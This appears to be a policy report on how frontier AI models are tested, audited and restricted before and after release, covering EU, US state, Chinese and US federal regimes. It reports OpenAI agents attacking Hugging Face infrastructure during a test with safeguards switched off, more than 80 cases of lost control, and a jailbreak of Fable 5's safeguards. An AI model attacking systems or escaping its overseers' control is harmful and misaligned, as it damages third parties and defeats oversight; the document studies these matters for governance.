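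State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI could already shut its model down, so the shutdown requirement would have added little. Auditors might have noticed the weak monitoring if they had examined the test environment, but an annual audit could easily have happened before the problem arose in May.

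General law applies to internal testing, but only after the damage. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these cases as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

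### Tests, reports and whistleblowers

METR calls on companies to at least test a model for dangerous capabilities before many employees use it. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a capability test, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see its models' full capabilities. A duty to test earlier would therefore also need security standards for the test environment. Otherwise, it could make companies run dangerous models before they know how to contain them.

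Testing a model with its safeguards on is safer, but it could miss what the model can do without them. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

A government can learn something from regular reports about models it would otherwise never hear about, but the company writes those reports. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. An official who received only a summary of the report could not have found these weaknesses. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but officials have to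 discover a false statement before they can punish it.

Outsiders can check such claims if they can use the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. This voluntary pilot shows that competing companies can let the same outsider examine unreleased models. A government could require such access at regular intervals and whenever a company gives a model important new tools or permissions.

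Incident reports would be more useful if they included near misses, but officials would also receive many false alarms. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 cases suggests that the number would be manageable for one company, although a broader definition would produce more. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. The public would still learn little, because people can't obtain the incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state will publish a yearly report about them.

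Whistleblowers can reveal what a company does not disclose. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns. An engineer on another team who notices strange behaviour in a model may not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

Recent events at OpenAI show why employees may hesitate. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator, and a law could settle that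 more reliably than a company policy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to having them on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A consultant who wants to keep a large customer has a reason to be lenient. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

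METR's six staff at Anthropic are more independent. Since 15 October they have had access to internal tools, but not to customer data, communications with lawyers or, usually, the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. So far, only METR has this level of access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

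The four assessors that OpenAI named in November have much less freedom than its employees. thezvi reports that Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks and that Transluce can't tell the public about results for models used only inside OpenAI. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

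The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had similar limits. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, and Mission Local reports that they could study only 18 days of activity. They learned a lot about the agents but could say little about why the warnings in May and June had not led OpenAI to stop.

Embedded evaluators might not have prevented the attack. If they had seen the alert on 27 June, they might have asked why the run was continuing, but nobody would have had to listen to them. They might also have missed the alert. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a whole frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. A law could make the evaluators more effective by requiring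 companies to show them every serious alert and letting them go straight to a regulator with the power to stop a test.

### Secrecy, security and the burden on research

Commercial secrecy is a better reason to keep information from the public than from a regulator. This applies to the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Evaluators who work for several companies could still leak secrets, but regulators in other industries handle equally sensitive material. Kwon and Casper point to the American nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which submit their trial plans before testing begins. Anthropic compares its own evaluators to bank examiners, but unlike those evaluators, bank examiners don't need the consent of the company they inspect.

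Sharing information also creates security risks. Every extra person with access is another target for spies, and a government database of dangerous capabilities would be an attractive one. METR concedes that keeping a model secret offers some protection, though secrecy did not protect Hugging Face. Regulators can reduce the risk of sharing, but not eliminate it, by examining material at the company instead of collecting copies and by limiting who sees it. Anthropic gave METR's staff company laptops for their work, and SB 53 limits access to reports on internal use to officials with "a specific need to know the information".

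The most difficult objection is the burden on research, because companies develop, test and use a model at the same time. If every experiment needed a report, safety research would slow down along with other work. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. The last condition would have covered the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it would also cover many harmless experiments that researchers run to make models safer. A limit on the total computation used to run a model would be easier to check, though less closely related to danger.

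A regulator could keep the burden low by requiring very little for most experiments, perhaps just isolation from the internet and a record of alerts. It could reserve outside review for experiments with capable agents that can run code or reach other systems. Those experiments are expensive, and companies already plan and monitor them, so the extra work would add relatively little to their cost.

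## What do the laws in force require before release?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act requires tests and lets the European Commission take a model off the market after release. The three states mainly require developers to follow safety policies that the developers write themselves. China screens generative AI services before public release, but mostly for the content they produce.

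### The EU's duty to test

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", usually those above its compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities, and the developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it is an exception. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs months ahead, the Commission can learn of a model well before its release.

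*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Article 55 also requires the evaluation to meet the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers can use their own staff for all of this, and no official has to approve the results.

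The Code of Practice sets out the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and commit not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Companies therefore set their own limits, as they do in the United States.

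Signatories also have to bring in independent evaluators. According to CSIS, a developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified experts. Industry objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models makes sense for a minor upgrade, but the developer has to judge that two models are alike before any outsider has tested the new one.

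By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory must send a model report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The report covers the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluations. It also explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgement. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later.

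A report that arrives on launch day gives officials no time to study it before the public has access to the model. If the weights are open, people could download them for three weeks before the full report is due. The report is more useful as a record. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, officials can check whether the company looked for the danger and what it concluded.

In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must find another way to show that it meets them.

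The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

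It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a launch it expected to be dangerous. The Act defines a provider largely as someone who places a model on the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no power over a model not yet offered in Europe. In any case, the company doesn't have to wait for an answer before launching.

### California and the developer's own promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The real number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. Anthropic, for example, has no model on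 the list but has written a framework to comply with SB 53.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must include basic facts in the report, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

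"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use. Giving Mythos Preview to a few partners for defensive work would probably count, even though Anthropic never released it to the public. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count, so outsiders can test a model before the report is due.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The law doesn't list any tests or set a level of danger at which the developer must hold a model back. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that could help novices make biological weapons unless filters block such requests, releasing the model without the filters would break the law. The same release could be legal if the developer had promised only that managers would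 consider the test results.

A company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The wording seems to allow a company to weaken a commitment, release a model under the new terms and tell the public up to a month later.

Companies therefore have some reason to promise little in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and can go further than the law. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not violate the duty to follow the framework. However, SB 53 bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

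Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish a transparency report but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. The law doesn't let the state block a release. California could ask a court for an order under its general laws, as it has in its lawsuit against OpenAI, but it would have to persuade a judge.

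The state also has no routine way to check that a company follows its framework, since the statute sets up no inspections and requires no audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and their own suspicions.

### Voluntary auditors in California, compulsory ones in Illinois

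On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of trustworthy auditors. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organisations". Applicants will have to show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. They can charge those companies market rates, but not fees that depend on the result.

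Developers don't have to hire an auditor under SB 813. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model. But if someone sues a developer over harm that its model caused, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore want an audit.

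According to CSIS, California's legislators added compulsory outside assessment to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped it from their law. Of the three states, only Illinois kept an audit requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. That could exclude a firm that runs a joint business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site without copying them or taking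 notes.

The audit examines whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, but it doesn't have to establish whether any model is safe. A company could therefore set its danger threshold very high, follow its procedures and receive a clean report.

A yearly audit also does little to control individual releases. At a company that trains models as quickly as Anthropic, an auditor could be reviewing decisions about models that newer ones have already replaced. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Even the copy the attorney general can request may omit trade secrets, so officials could miss the evidence behind a reassuring conclusion. Audits could still improve testing over time, because staff have a reason to keep proper records if they know an outsider will read them.

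### Registration in New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version legislators first passed would have banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It uses the same size thresholds and requires a published framework and a transparency report by the time of release.

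One section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not what the model can do. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of 1,000 dollars a day. Illinois will require a similar statement from 2027, a year before it requires developers to publish a framework.

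Officials can use these registers to find out whom to call in an emergency, but the registers give them no grounds to refuse a dangerous model. A large developer in either state can be liable for more serious violations, such as ignoring its own framework, for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could strengthen the state's law, because it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. For instance, it could ask developers for more detail about their test results without new legislation. It has no power to approve models. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions in that state's law each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

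Federal law could override all three states' laws. CSIS notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and that the administration wants Congress to replace them with lighter national rules. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits. That condition would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress explicitly overrode the Illinois law.

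### What China checks before launch

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China that have "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, manages the registers.

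The duty to carry out a security assessment depends on how a company offers a model, not on how capable the model is. A public chatbot with modest capabilities needs an assessment, but a much stronger model that a company uses only internally does not. The Western laws instead use compute thresholds, which leave out small models however many people use them.

The rules are also stricter in practice than their wording suggests. The Interim Measures require an assessment and a filing but don't call the result a licence, and the older rules on algorithms let providers file up to ten working days after launch. But the regulator expects providers of large public chatbots to complete a separate model filing before they launch, which works much like an approval requirement for those services. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation.

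Carvao describes the system as closely tied to information control and content restrictions, and the technical standard for the assessments supports this. The 2024 version, TC260-003, lists 31 risks in five groups, covering political content, discrimination, commercial violations, the rights of others, and reliability in sensitive uses. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer.

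Such pass rates may be high enough to keep most objectionable answers from the public, but would be far too low for dangerous capabilities. If a model refused to help with a cyberattack 95% of the time, someone who made 14 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting an answer. The standard also tests the service rather than the underlying model.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who is covered | What must happen before release | Who checks | Can anyone stop the release? |
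|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks; signatories also send the AI Office a model report by launch, or an interim one | The Commission and its AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | No approval needed; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
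| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | Follow the company's own framework; publish a transparency report by launch | The attorney general; outside audits are voluntary | Not under SB 53; a court might under general law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to the state | As in California, plus registration of large developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Not on safety grounds |
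| Illinois' SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | As in California | Registration from 2027; from 2028, a framework as in California | The state's emergency agency and attorney general; yearly outside audits from 2028 | Not on safety grounds |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Complete a security assessment and filing | The Cyberspace Administration | Yes in practice, for the services covered |

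China requires clearance before release but screens mainly for content. The American states and the EU broadly make developers test and disclose under their own frameworks, but the EU requires more. The state laws make a developer's promise to test legally binding without specifying what it must contain. In the EU, the Act itself requires testing, so a company can't remove that duty by rewriting its framework, and the Commission can run its own tests.

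The description of China applies to large public services, but models that companies don't offer to the public can remain outside the system. No regime in the table both makes developers wait before release and requires tests for the capabilities that could cause the largest harm. China can hold back a chatbot's release, but its standard barely addresses hacking or biological weapons. The EU requires tests for those dangers but allows release before officials have read the results.

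### The first year of compliance

SB 53 has the longest record of the three state laws, though that record is still short. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. On this view, the law should be judged by whether officials now learn things they would otherwise have missed.

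The study suggests that California has not yet built enough capacity for verification. Singer and colleagues want the state to strengthen its network of evaluators and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They leave some basic questions to implementation, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the problem with incident reporting, since a California official said it fell below the reporting threshold.

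The study's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, and several have since moved to organisations with a stake in it. One now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They generally support the law's approach, which makes their concern that the state lacks information more credible.

It is harder to say whether SB 53 has led to better tests. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The law had not yet taken effect, so the figure can serve as a baseline. An increase since then would show that companies disclose more, but not necessarily that their tests have improved.

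The EU's record is even shorter, because by the end of November 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than four months. Before ordering a measure, it can request information, evaluate the model and open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer may offer binding commitments. A case could easily take longer than four months, so the absence of a withdrawal order by then would be weak evidence of whether developers comply.

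### When the threat of withdrawal improves testing

The Commission's power to withdraw a model can affect what a developer does before release, even if the Commission never uses that power. Suppose another month of testing a hosted model and fixing the problems found would cost a company 20 million euros, including lost sales. There is a 10% chance that the Commission will later find a serious danger and withdraw the model, but the extra work would reduce that chance to 2%. If a withdrawal would cost the company 400 million euros, the extra month saves it 0.08 × 400 million = 32 million euros on average, which is more than the 20 million it costs.

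The result depends on whether the company expects to be caught. If the Commission finds a quarter as many dangers, the chances of withdrawal fall to 2.5% and 0.5%, and the extra month saves only 8 million euros on average. The Commission therefore needs skilled testers of its own, even though it approves nothing in advance. A fine capped at 1 million dollars could not by itself justify the extra month, though a company may also fear lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

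For the same reason, rapid releases can weaken the threat of withdrawal, even if the Commission eventually catches every dangerous model. If the model would earn the 400 million euros evenly over six months before a newer one replaced it, and the Commission took five months to withdraw it, the company would lose only about 67 million euros. The extra testing would then save it about 5 million.

The threat of withdrawal is weakest for models with open weights. A company that earns little from hosting a model loses little revenue if the Commission withdraws it, and people keep the copies they have downloaded. The EU's fine still gives the company a reason to test, because the maximum depends on the company's total turnover, not its income from that model. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 300 million euros.

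Companies might also respond to the threat by looking less hard for problems, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability has to decide what to do about it and may have to explain that decision to the authorities. If it runs a weak test instead, it can truthfully report that it found nothing. Under SB 53, weak testing may be legal if the company's framework promises nothing stronger. The EU discourages it by making inadequate evaluation itself a violation, but the Commission has to show that the tests fell short of the state of the art.

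## What happened when the US government began reviewing models in 2026?

The United States has no federal law like the EU's that lets officials take a dangerous AI model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect, and Anthropic's newest models were out of service for almost three weeks. Two weeks into that suspension, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model at the government's request. Both happened while officials were still designing a review that the White House described as voluntary.

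### Testing by agreement

In April, restricting a model was still the developer's choice. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and chose which partners could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to fix their software before other companies' models caught up, and planned to offer models of this class more widely once its safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs.

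Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials, but no law gave the officials a say in who could use it. Anthropic, a private company, therefore decided which banks and software makers could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems before others got access.

The government did its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk.

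NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The total of 40 doesn't show how long the tests took or whether any of them changed a release. CAISI also has no authority to restrict a model, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. CAISI can detect a danger, but the developer or another part of the government has to act on it.

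### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order meant to turn these arrangements into a regular process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, makes that decision after consulting White House officials and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.

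The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. If the public release comes two weeks after that, the public could wait 44 days from the start of the review. A draft that Trump abandoned in May had set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

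Thirty days is workable for testing hacking skills. METR needs one to two weeks in practice for a large evaluation, so government testers could run one, improve their setup and run another. They would not have time for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study with novices, but the order doesn't call for one because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons would not be a covered model, though CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

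The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under the order but doesn't take away their powers under other laws.

Breaking Defense (2026) argues that companies can't opt out of the NSA's part in the system. The director can designate a model without the developer's consent, but the order doesn't let the NSA demand a copy of an unreleased model. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the agency may be unable to test the model until other people can use it.

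### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

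At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted by Bloomberg (2026), was that Anthropic get an individual licence before sending either model to any other country or making it available to any foreign national anywhere, including those on its own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

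| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public had Fable 5, and selected partners had Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations had Mythos 5, and no customers had Fable 5 |
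| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public had Fable 5, and approved US organisations had Mythos 5 |

The licence requirement lasted 18 days and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days, so reports give both figures. Some Mythos 5 users got the model back after two weeks, but others, including international partners, were still waiting in July.

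In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them indirectly, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. The letter gave Anthropic no specific details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic checked the report and found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same things. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

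The government disputes that it overreacted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic claims that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because very strong safeguards may still be inadequate for a very dangerous model. CAISI's assessment is not public, so outsiders can't check either account.

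The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" the company to cooperate. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concerns and whether it had asked for a voluntary fix.

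### What Anthropic promised

The models returned after talks between Anthropic and senior officials. Fortune (2026), carrying Bloomberg's reporting, describes meetings between Lutnick and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, and an assurance that the restrictions would end once the company addressed the government's concerns. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

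Commerce's conditions went beyond that repair. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw Lutnick's letter of 30 June, report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Agencies often attach such conditions to product licences, but these also covered models Anthropic had not yet built.

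The company separately offered government testers earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for the tests. If it keeps these promises, officials will know more about its next models than they knew about Fable 5.

Reviewers before the launch either missed the weakness that Amazon's researchers reported or did not consider it serious. If Anthropic is right that the weakness was minor, the suspension was a false alarm that left customers without the model for 19 days. If Commerce is right, thousands of hours of testing failed to prevent the release of a model that foreign intelligence services could have misused. Either way, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

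Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has started drafting a system for scoring jailbreaks. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many different harmful tasks it unlocks, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because other models could already do the same. Developers benefit from low scores, though, so a government would need its own testers to check them.

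### Export controls on a chatbot

Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. They can also apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's country.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

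In the law firm's view, several parts of this action were new. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred, and most Fable users only sent requests to Anthropic's servers. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors doubted that BIS already had that power. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign national.

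An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A court can struggle to decide such a question in 18 days, so most of the harm from a short suspension may occur before a judge reviews it.

The letter was quick because few people had to agree to it. Kessler told the committee that such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping this approval saves time, which matters if a dangerous model is already in use, but it also leaves fewer people to notice if the evidence is weak.

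### The launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, having already shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI gave the government the partners' names. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. The restricted phase lasted about two weeks.

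OpenAI had rated Sol, the strongest of the three models, below Critical, the company's highest danger category for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete, working attack by itself. The government still wanted a restricted launch for Sol, for reasons that are not public.

OpenAI went along with the request but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders. It called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release.

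### An unpublished framework and a public accord

In late July the government was close to finishing the framework required by the June order. Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House completed the framework in August but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* described the result as a de facto licensing system.

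The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, is a separate, public set of voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines with officials on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce how it will prevent its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

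These commitments could cover earlier stages of development than the June order does, including incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the deadlines for having controls in place don't specify how well those controls have to work.

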